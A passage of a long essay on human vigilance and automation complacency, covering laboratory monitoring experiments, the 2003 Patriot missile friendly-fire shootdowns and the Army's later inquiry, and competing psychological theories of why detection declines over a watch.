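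In the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown. The participants now had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the variable group, even though those needing a response had become far more common.

Another possible explanation is that the variable group stayed alert because every second block contained many failures. If so, the participants with constant low reliability should have done best, because all of their blocks contained many failures. They did not do significantly better than those with constant high reliability. This comparison is weak, however, because it divides one group of a 24-person study in half, and participants with high reliability had only two failures to find in each block, so a single miss halved their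 score.

The experimenters had given everyone the same instruction to concentrate on the other tasks. This may explain part of the low detection rate, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups.

The second experiment removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving participants only the automated meters to watch. They now detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. If boredom caused the vigilance decrement, they should have detected fewer failures than in the first experiment, because watching four meters for half an hour is duller than flying a simulated aircraft.

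Both levels of automation were poor by operational standards, because few people would put up with a warning system that missed one fault in eight. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities between 99 and 100 per cent, but they did not test such systems. Their participants had to find between 12 and 42 failures an hour, comparable to the 24 signals an hour in the original Clock Test.

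### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, studied a case closer to supervising a reliable machine. Their automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, either in the first ten minutes or the last ten. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

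People with three tasks were worse at detecting the automation's failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine by hand. More of them noticed the failure when it came early than when it came late. The group with the simple vigilance task showed the same decline. Those who only monitored the engine display did equally well whether the failure came early or late.

Participants who met the failure late had been watching for longer and had also seen about 20 more minutes of faultless automation, so either fatigue or growing trust could explain why people with three tasks missed more late failures. But people who monitored only the engine display watched for just as long and saw the same faultless record, and their performance did not decline. Neither time nor a good record was enough to cause the decline on this display, so the other tasks must have contributed.

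This design gives only one result per participant, noticed or not noticed, so it cannot show when an individual's attention began to drift. But it avoids teaching participants during the session that the automation is unreliable. In the 1993 experiments, each failure a participant noticed was also a reminder to keep checking.

### How complacency differs from the decrement

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. As in the vigilance decrement, people detect less as time passes, but the decrement appears in people who watch a single display with no automation to rely on. In the 1993 experiments, complacency depended on having other tasks to do and on what people had learned about the machine. Two groups whose automation failed equally often on average performed very differently.

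The time course also differed. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest, but the constant group in the 1992 report continued to detect few failures over four separate half-hour sessions. If people miss failures because they have learned to rely on the machine, replacing the operator every half-hour will not help much when the replacement has also learned to rely on it. This is a particular concern where a whole unit shares that trust in its equipment, as the US Army later feared its Patriot crews did.

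Ignoring a reliable machine can also be sensible. Every look at the meters takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel, and if the automation is handling most malfunctions, that attention may be more useful elsewhere. Another experiment in the 1992 report gives this view some support. It concerned adaptive automation, in which tasks pass back and forth between person and computer. Automating one task improved people's performance on others, although the benefit faded with practice. However, people supervised the automated tasks rather poorly. When Parasuraman and colleagues asked afterwards about small irregularities in the automation, participants reported half of those in the joystick task, 40 per cent of those on the meters and a quarter of those in the fuel task. They may have noticed some of the rest but forgotten them, because the experimenters did not ask after every block.

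If the constant-reliability group had been putting its attention to better use elsewhere, it should have done better than the variable group at the joystick or the fuel task. It did not do significantly better at either, and the variable group caught many more failures. Perhaps the measures were too crude to detect a small difference, especially in the fuel task, where scores varied greatly between people, but the result counts against the idea that the constant group had found the best division of attention.

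### How often an operator ought to look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures cannot by themselves demonstrate complacency. Someone watching several displays can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Complacency means looking less often than the best rate, so to prove it an experimenter must work out that rate and record how often people look. The 1993 experiments had measured whether people responded to failures and how fast. In a passage reproduced by Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word itself, because to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

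The ten-second limit in the 1992 experiment can illustrate their point. If a single glance takes in all four meters, a person who looks every ten seconds will catch every failure. One who looks every 20 seconds will catch half, and one who looks every 12.5 seconds will catch 80 per cent, about as many as the variable group. Whether looking every 20 seconds is complacent depends on how much time and attention a look takes compared with how much harm a missed failure does.

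In this simple case, the best rate of looking can be calculated. Looking every ten seconds takes 60 looks in a ten-minute block. Automation that is 87.5 per cent reliable fails twice in that time, so catching each failure takes 30 looks. Automation that is 56 per cent reliable fails seven times, so catching each failure takes between eight and nine. Looking half as often halves both the effort and the number of failures caught, so the number of looks per failure caught stays the same. Someone who thinks missing a failure is worse than making 30 looks should therefore look every ten seconds at either level of reliability. Someone willing to make only 20 looks to catch a failure should look every ten seconds at the less reliable automation and ignore the more reliable one.

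*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modelled the problem in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best strategy was again the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, which fits the idea that they were not watching as they should. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. Both findings depend on the penalties chosen for the model.

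An air defence unit would have difficulty applying this standard to its own operators. How often an operator should look depends on how often the computer makes mistakes, and nobody has a good count of wrong classifications on quiet shifts. An investigator who finds that an operator missed a wrong classification can't conclude from that alone that the operator was looking too seldom.

### From waiting to fighting

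All of these experiments kept the overall workload fairly steady, whereas a military crew may have almost nothing to do for hours and then have to fight. In 1993 the US National Research Council published a study of such changes in workload. Army doctrine at the time called for tank crews to wait at the edge of a battle zone for up to 72 hours before combat. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the study, examines how well a crew would detect targets after such a wait. Hundreds of studies of vigilance were available, but the chapter reports "very little information" about what happens to detection when the quiet period ends.

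The available evidence came from laboratory experiments in which conditions changed during a watch. Experimenters compared people who went through the change with people who had worked under the new conditions from the start.

| Experiment | Change during the watch | Performance after the change, compared with people who had the new conditions throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Krulewitz and colleagues, 1975 | Slow events to fast events | Considerably worse |
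| | Fast events to slow events | Better |
| Gluckman, 1990 | One monitoring task to two | About the same |
| | Two monitoring tasks to one | Worse immediately afterwards |
| See, 1992 | Conspicuous signals to faint ones | About the same |
| | Faint signals to conspicuous ones | About the same |

Wiener had found a result similar to Krulewitz's in 1977, when he changed the event rate between sessions instead of within one. This suggests a contrast effect, in which people find a fast stream of events more demanding if they are used to a slow one. This effect cannot explain Gluckman's results, because switching from an easier task to a harder one did no extra harm to performance. Performance suffered instead after the hard period had ended, so the chapter suggests that crews might perform poorly on sentry duty after a battle.

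An air raid would both fill an operator's screen with tracks and give the operator more to do. Krulewitz's result implies that a quiet watch before the raid would make the operator worse at detecting errors among those tracks, while Gluckman's implies that it would do no harm. Each experiment changed only one condition, so they do not show what would happen when both change at once.

The participants also started in a very different state from a crew that had waited three days beside a vehicle, because even those with the lighter workload had been monitoring a display throughout. After three days, lost sleep could matter more than contrast. In a 1973 study of simulated radar by Bergström and colleagues, detections fell from 100 to 70 per cent as time without sleep increased from six to 66 hours. Detections would presumably fall less in a crew that took turns sleeping.

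The start of combat also brings noise. According to the chapter, loud continuous noise hardly affects people who monitor a single source but impairs those who monitor several. It also makes people more confident. In Broadbent and Gregory's 1965 experiment, participants exposed to noise said more often that they were sure, one way or the other. Robert Hockey found in 1970 that people in noise attended more to central, important events and neglected those at the edges. An operator in noise might therefore watch the track that seemed most threatening and overlook a wrong classification elsewhere on the screen.

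To recognise a wrong classification, the operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge observed that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who only supervise an automatic plant do not build up this knowledge in the same way, so if they suddenly have to act, they have little information to go on until they have had time to check and think. An air defence operator can be in the same position even after hours at the console before a raid, if the computer has been doing the work and the operator has had no reason to follow the tracks closely.

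## The Patriot shootdowns and the Army's vigilance inquiry, 2003–2017

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, as the aircraft descended towards its base. The pilot and navigator died instantly. Official accounts give the date as 22 March, which it still was in Greenwich Mean Time.

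The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were monitoring for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No reply came, and the crew fired in self-defence.

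The computer had classified the track partly by its flight profile and partly by the missing IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, so a wide range of flight paths could meet them, including the Tornado's as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado sent no IFF reply because its equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The aircrew could follow the procedures for returning without IFF only if they knew it had failed. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

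The Patriot crew also had little other information to check the classification against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that with that picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

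The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure has better support, because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could have waited a little before firing, and the board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

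Early reports had blamed the aircrew. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the Tornado had failed to re-enter Kuwait through a cleared zone, and other press accounts said the crew had forgotten to switch on their IFF. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures and that the navigator had not disabled the IFF. It listed eight contributory factors, which did not include the Patriot operators' attention. The most closely related factor was firing doctrine and training, because the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in identifying false alarms.

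US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Its investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the RAF findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

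### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to prevent another mistaken launch without giving up automatic mode. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they left batteries in automatic but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave them a second look at each track, but if the computer already had a target, the launcher would fire as soon as it was returned to ready.

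Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the Central Command findings reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and decided the missile was heading for its own position. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But systems of the same design can make the same error, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

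*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion during the war, adds details of the display from unnamed Army sources. The second battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery, and the track resembled none of the false tracks the crews had seen before. An officer in the command centre ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready, and two missiles launched automatically.

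Hawley writes that this officer, the tactical director, only wanted to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the official summary as finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", without specifying which ones.

The source of the track remains unclear. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken an aircraft for a missile, and Hawley gave the same account in 2007. In 2017, however, he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track. On this account, the interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted target, detected no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

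The two accounts imply different things about what a more careful operator could have noticed. According to Riggs, the crew could press a tab to display more data on a track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone had checked. If the computer had mislabelled a real aircraft, its speed should have revealed the mistake. But if the track came from interference, the displayed speed might have matched a missile's, and checking it might have reassured the crew.

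Another battery, about 100 miles further south, did make the check that night. Riggs reports that on its screen, the aircraft flying with White's also changed from an unknown symbol to a missile symbol. The crew had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were not necessarily more careful than the crew that fired, since they were further from the supposed threat and had more time. Still, the case shows that a Patriot crew could catch such an error when it had time to look.

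An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and obviously based on hindsight. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the 18 per cent measures

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. These figures give the 18 per cent fratricide rate in Hawley's 2007 report. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a *60 Minutes* broadcast, instead reports that Patriot attacked friendly targets in three of 12 uses. It may have counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, although Patriot was the target there.

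The rate is very imprecise because it is based on only 11 engagements, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. It measures the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The share of friendly aircraft that Patriot attacked was tiny, since the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

It is also not the share of the computer's errors that operators missed, which can't be calculated without knowing how many false or misclassified tracks appeared in total. Riggs writes that there were hundreds. If there were 200 and two led to a launch, the other 99 per cent did not. Operators would not deserve credit for all of those, because some tracks presumably vanished by themselves or threatened nothing Patriot was defending, and launchers on standby could not fire at any of them.

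Crews did stop some mistaken engagements. On the day after White's death, according to Riggs, the screen of the battery that had fired at him showed 15 tracks labelled as ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

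### General Vane's question

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. In his email, he asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators, a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory named its study the Patriot Vigilance Project after the first of these concerns, not after anything the study found.

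Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on the first phase. They read the documents of the official boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how air defence had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than have the team dissect the two incidents again.

This was a case study of two accidents whose outcomes were already known. The team could trace how decisions made over 20 years had combined, but not how much each had contributed. The team did not test how well operators detected wrong classifications, or whether they detected fewer as a watch went on.

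Its explanation began with Patriot's design. Designers had automated functions without enough regard for the effect on operators, who had to handle whatever the system could not. Nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but upgrades did not fully fix this, and crews' training and procedures did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed, without ever testing it, that operators would compensate for the errors.

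Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the Army to trust it. In *Machine Failing*, a study of software and military accidents, Ding (2024) notes that a Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in the last days of the war. Even so, the Army's air defence culture came to emphasise "trusting the system without question".

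Training added to the problem. The Army's board of inquiry criticised its "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal a weapon for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries and the command centre. Hawley's team concluded that by the time the war started, crews were likely to rely on the automation more than was warranted. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, had acknowledged as early as September 2003 that training problems might have contributed to the friendly fire.

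### Two recommendations and the Defense Science Board

The team briefed Vane in October 2004 and made two recommendations. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe the first as redefining operators' roles to provide "meaningful human oversight". They meant that operators' supervision of the automation should be "actual and not theoretical", and that operators should consciously think through each decision to shoot or hold fire. A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends would not meet this standard, even though a person presses the button.

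The second recommendation was to develop more effective crews and reconsider how much expertise the job requires. Hawley later explained that the team had deliberately chosen "expertise" over "training". Repeating the same drills more often would not help an operator recognise a situation that was not in them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions. Its task force finished work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane, so it did not simply adopt the team's findings. But both groups drew on the military's own investigations, so their conclusions were not entirely independent.

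The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share information well enough, so a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". Finally, Patriot ran largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board advised moving towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

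The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements clearly successful and the ninth probably so. Its recommendations carried an unavoidable risk to that defence. Giving a person extra time to check a track would protect friendly aircraft, but it could use up the only time available to fire at a short-range ballistic missile.

### What the Army changed

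Hawley's team stayed for several years to help carry out its recommendations. In 2006 it observed an operational test of new Patriot software, which included an enlarged command post where more people could examine each engagement. The change reflected a view in the air defence branch that two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone. Crews still committed simulated fratricides during the test, and the conditions that had led to real ones in Iraq, such as lost network connections and badly matched tracks, were still too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that the existing training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the new software.

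One of the clearest improvements was a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that under this setting the operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. With Weapon Safe on, an order to ready the launchers should not fire them, so the control addresses the mistake that killed White without requiring anyone to be more attentive.

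Training changed less. Hawley's team demonstrated a course in which experts coached crews through difficult scenarios, with positive results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its teaching around such coaching. By 2017 instructors encouraged trainees to question the system's classifications and showed them how, and courses included incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and routine transfers still moved people on before they became proficient. Similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

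The Air Force had meanwhile taken away Patriot units' authority to engage on their own, even in self-defence, and in 2017 it still had to approve every shot. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for permission. No more Iraqi missiles came after the rule took effect in 2003, so it went untested during the war.

### Hawley's claim about untrained crews

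In 2011 Hawley wrote that inadequately trained operators and extensive automation can add up to a "de facto fully automated system". In 2017 he repeated the claim as one of the hard lessons of his 35 years with Patriot, this time dropping the qualifier "can". The argument is that a person who cannot tell when the computer is wrong has no basis for overruling it. The weapon then acts as it would with nobody at the console, although the Army can still report that a human is in control.

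Hawley's claim describes a crew that always accepts the computer's recommendation, but not every poorly prepared crew does. In semi-automatic mode, even a sleeping operator prevents a launch, because the system needs approval to fire. The Patriot crews of 2003 also did better than the claim implies. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 and the one that ignored 15 supposed missiles both overruled the computer, presumably after much the same training as the other crews. The claim is more convincing as a warning about the seconds after a credible threat appears, when a crew without the skill to judge it will tend to do what the computer recommends.

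He also came to doubt that better training was the remedy. In 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he called sustained high vigilance an "unrealistic performance expectation". If he is right, better training can help a crew judge a track it is already examining, but it cannot keep the crew alert through the quiet hours before the track appears.

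Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode long before the war. He wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, but the Army Research Laboratory did not publish it until 2005. A warrant officer who had investigated the shootdowns told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley, however, thinks his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make but is very weak at predicting when or how often.

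### Was it a vigilance failure?

The job Vane described closely resembles the conditions that vigilance researchers study. Operators spent long periods watching a largely automatic system whose serious errors were rare, and they had learned to expect it to be right. Both shootdowns also happened after midnight, during the hours of the only shift in which Ross Pigeau's NORAD study found a decline.

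Nobody measured a vigilance decrement in either crew. The public findings do not include how long either crew had been on watch or awake, and two incidents are far too few to show a trend.

The Patriot crews also behaved unlike typical inattentive observers, such as Mackworth's participants, who failed to report a signal. The crews noticed the missile symbol and acted on it within a minute or less. They failed to detect that the symbol was wrong, which required information that was missing or that they had no time to look up. The battery that shot down White was on high alert because intelligence officers had predicted chemical missile attacks in that area. Telling its crew to be more vigilant might have made them watch harder for missiles and fire sooner.

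Automation complacency fits somewhat better, but Raja Parasuraman's participants learned to rely on their automation by watching it work, whereas doctrine taught Patriot crews to trust theirs. White's death is especially hard to explain by past reliability. The battalion had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion, and in Kuwait its soldiers believed they had nearly shot down another F/A-18. In Parasuraman's experiments, people whose automation was visibly inconsistent monitored it more closely.

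One way to separate these explanations is to ask what would have changed if a rested operator with the same training had taken over the console a few minutes before each launch.

| Contributing factor | Would a fresh operator have helped? |
|---|---|
| Tornado's IFF fault and the battery's missing codes | No |
| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | No |
| No access to the wider air picture | No |
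| Doctrine of firing early and trusting the system | No, the replacement would have learned the same doctrine |
| Nobody checked the F/A-18 track's speed | Possibly, if there was time |
| Tactical director overlooked the automatic mode | Possibly, though stress or unclear procedures could have caused the same mistake |

Most of these factors would have been equally dangerous at any point in a watch, so the evidence points mainly to poor information, design and training. Fatigue or a decline in attention may have contributed, particularly to the last two items, but nothing in the public record shows that it did.

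The Army could have investigated this with the method that Coastal Command used in 1944. False tracks were common enough that analysts could have sorted them by how long the operator had been on watch, then compared how often crews questioned them early and late in a watch. This would have required a reliable log of the tracks and the crews' responses, but according to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White was working.

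## Competing explanations of the decline, 1997–2026

A complete log from the Patriot batteries could have shown whether crews questioned fewer tracks late in a watch, but not why. Psychologists have several explanations for such a decline, which lead to conflicting advice. If watching wears people out, crews need shorter watches and as little extra work as possible, but if monotony makes their minds wander, they may need more to do.

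### Watching as hard work

For a long time, most researchers considered keeping watch undemanding and attributed the decline to falling arousal in understimulated people. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed research on types of task, workload, brain activity and stress, and argued that keeping watch is demanding and stressful.

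According to resource depletion theory, attention draws on a limited supply of mental capacity. A watch uses it up faster than the observer can restore it, leaving less and less for telling signals from non-signals. The theory therefore predicts a loss of sensitivity, especially in demanding tasks. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, defend the theory and describe two versions of it, one with a single general supply and one with separate supplies for different kinds of work.

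Some of the evidence comes from what people report after a watch. Researchers usually measure workload with a NASA questionnaire, on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and two other aspects of a task from 0 to 100. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (2018), Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues had students spend about 12 minutes watching a screen for certain words. The students rated the overall workload of the easier version at 51 on average, and their distress scores rose by about a third. In a harder version, distress scores rose by 70 per cent.

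These ratings show that people find watching taxing, but they do not show why. Keeping one's mind on a dull display also takes effort. Smit and colleagues, whose 2004 study supports depletion theory, themselves attributed the demands of a watch to its monotony.

Measurements of blood flow depend less on what people say about themselves. Ultrasound through the skull can measure how fast blood moves through the arteries that supply the brain. According to Fraulini and colleagues, blood flow speeds up when a watch begins and then slows as it goes on. It slows more in successive tasks, where observers compare each item with a remembered standard, than in simultaneous ones. Boredom alone does not predict that difference, since both kinds of task are dull. In *The abbreviated vigilance task and cerebral hemo-dynamics*, Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2007) also found more activity in the right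 half of the brain than in the left during a 12-minute watch, which helps to show where in the brain the work is done but does not explain the decline.

Blood flow to the brain could slow either because the brain is running out of some resource or because the observer has stopped trying. A brain that is doing less work needs less blood, and people may give up sooner on a harder task.

*A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls depletion the most popular account of the decline but "at best a qualitative and vague model". The theory does not specify how much capacity each item uses or how quickly rest restores it. Frankmann and Adams made much the same complaint about the theories current in 1962.

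### Monotony and wandering thoughts

A rival explanation grew out of research on brain injury. In 1997 Robertson, Manly and colleagues published a test in which single digits appear one after another, and people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. This reverses the usual watch, in which people respond only to the rare item. Pressing soon becomes routine, and someone who presses at a 3 has presumably stopped thinking about the digits. Patients with brain injuries made more of these errors than healthy people did. Healthy people who made more errors also had more everyday slips of attention, according to both their own questionnaire answers and a relative's.

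One explanation is that a watch gives people too little to think about, so they carry on mindlessly or start thinking about something else. Buckley et al. (2016) describe this as an underload theory, in contrast to resource depletion, which attributes the decline to overload. It mainly predicts lapses, during which the observer misses even obvious signals, rather than a gradual dulling of the senses.

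But the key-pressing test may measure something other than mindlessness. A person who presses for nine digits in ten can fall into a quick rhythm that is hard to interrupt. *The vigilance decrement* cites a 2024 study by Bedi and colleagues, who linked the errors to this readiness to press. They also thought the digits were too easy to tell apart to test sustained attention well.

Grier and colleagues argued in 2003 that the decline reflects the limits of effortful attention rather than mindlessness. Fraulini and colleagues cite the 2003 experiment as evidence that making people respond continuously neither improves detection nor makes a watch less stressful. This is weaker evidence against mindlessness than it seems, because Robertson and Manly's test is based on the assumption that people can press a key continually while their minds wander.

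Jumping spiders also detect less over time, and their decline is hard to attribute to daydreaming. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2019 experiment in which people's detections fell from about 80 to 70 per cent over three periods of roughly four minutes, while those of the spiders fell from about 57 to 40 per cent. The decline in people may have a different cause, though, and not every animal shows a decline. Dolphins kept detecting target sounds for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half of the brain at a time.

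### Control, cost and incentives

In 2015 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed resource control theory, which combines parts of both accounts. In their theory, attention has a limited capacity, as in depletion theory, but it does not run down. Instead, people's executive control weakens, meaning their ability to keep attention on a chosen task, so a growing share of the capacity goes to other thoughts. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, think the theory explains better than depletion why performance can drop so quickly and recover after a brief break.

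*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested one of the main predictions of resource-control theory, that executive control declines together with vigilance, and found that it did. Depletion could also explain this result, because a watch that uses up a general mental capacity could weaken executive control too.

Opportunity-cost accounts explain the decline without assuming that any capacity fails. Attention given to the display cannot be used for anything else, and the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The longer nothing happens, the less worthwhile watching seems, so people attend less even though they could still do the task well.

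Incentives can help distinguish this idea from depletion, because a reward should not restore capacity that has run out. Sharpe and Tyndall describe a 2015 experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which people learned, after working at a task for some time, that how much longer they had to work depended on how well they did. Their accuracy returned to its initial level, and so did the widening of their pupils at each stimulus, a sign of engagement.

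This result is hard to reconcile with a literal depletion theory. Its defenders could reply that people keep some capacity in reserve for when it matters, but then the ordinary decline would be partly a decision to save effort, which is close to the opportunity-cost account. The announcement was also an interruption, like the telephone call to Norman Mackworth's participants, and may have helped even without an incentive.

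### When false alarms are already near zero

Depletion theory predicts that observers get worse at telling signals from non-signals, so measurements of this ability, known as sensitivity, should help to test it. The 1995 meta-analysis found losses of sensitivity in most conditions. In 2016, however, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many apparent losses in modern experiments might not be real.

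When observers become stricter about what they report, their hits and false alarms should both fall. But modern vigilance tasks are often so short or so easy that observers make hardly any false alarms even at the start. False alarms then have no room to fall, so only hits decline, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

The table shows how large the error can be. The observer's true sensitivity (d′) is 4.0 throughout. Hits fall from 84 to 72 per cent, as in Norman Mackworth's clock test, but only because the observer has become stricter about reporting signals. Each block contains 90 non-signals, so the observer will usually make no false alarms in either block. The experimenter replaces each zero with half a false alarm, a common convention.

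| | Hits | True false-alarm rate | Expected false alarms in 90 non-signals | True d′ | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 84% | 0.13% | 0.12 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Last block | 72% | 0.03% | 0.03 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Calculated sensitivity falls by 0.4, although the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

Thomson and his colleagues tested their argument by making false alarms more likely. Their participants worked online and saw about 46 words a minute, each for a fifth of a second. They had to respond to four-legged animals, such as "cougar" and "llama", which made up ten of the 100 words in each block. For one group, the other 90 were ordinary nouns like "apple" and "phone". For the other group, the 90 included ten lures, which were animals the experimenters did not count as four-legged, such as "lobster" and "walrus".

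When the experimenters counted false alarms to all non-signals, both groups appeared to become stricter and lose sensitivity. When they counted only false alarms to lures, the second group still became stricter, but its sensitivity did not decline.

Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the lures had changed the task. Participants had to sort three kinds of word instead of two, so there were three sensitivities to measure and two possible cut-offs. Thomson and his colleagues had compared only signals and lures, leaving out the neutral words that made up most of the watch and, according to depletion theory, caused most of the depletion. The critics also distrusted the results because participants could do the task anywhere and with anyone present. They pointed out that a lack of false alarms distorts the measured criterion as well as sensitivity.

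This last point is correct, but it does not show that the sensitivity losses are real. In the example above, the true criterion (c) rises by 0.4, while the calculated one rises by only 0.2. The calculation therefore understates the change in the criterion and shows a loss of sensitivity that did not occur.

Claypoole and colleagues, the same five psychologists, then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students, who sat in private cubicles, switched off their phones and handed over their watches. They reproduced Thomson's results with his corrected measures but not with the traditional ones. In both experiments, participants who saw lures also detected fewer of the real signals, which supports the complaint that lures do more than encourage false alarms. *Ceci N'Est Pas Un Walrus*, a later laboratory study of 126 people, also found that lures affected decision criteria.

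Another test of Thomson's argument needs no lures. *The vigilance decrement* describes a large 2021 study by Luna and colleagues in which sensitivity seemed to decline. As expected from Thomson's argument, the decline appeared only in participants who made hardly any false alarms, and not in those who began with a relatively high false-alarm rate.

Luna and colleagues had measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′ that many researchers adopted because it supposedly required no assumptions about bell curves. In simulations published the same year, McCarley and colleagues found that A′ falls whenever an observer moves away from a neutral criterion, even if true sensitivity is unchanged. A small decline in A′ is therefore poor evidence of depletion, and in Luna's experiments and similar ones A′ typically fell by only about 0.02, for instance from 0.926 to 0.905.

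### Separating lapses from lost sensitivity

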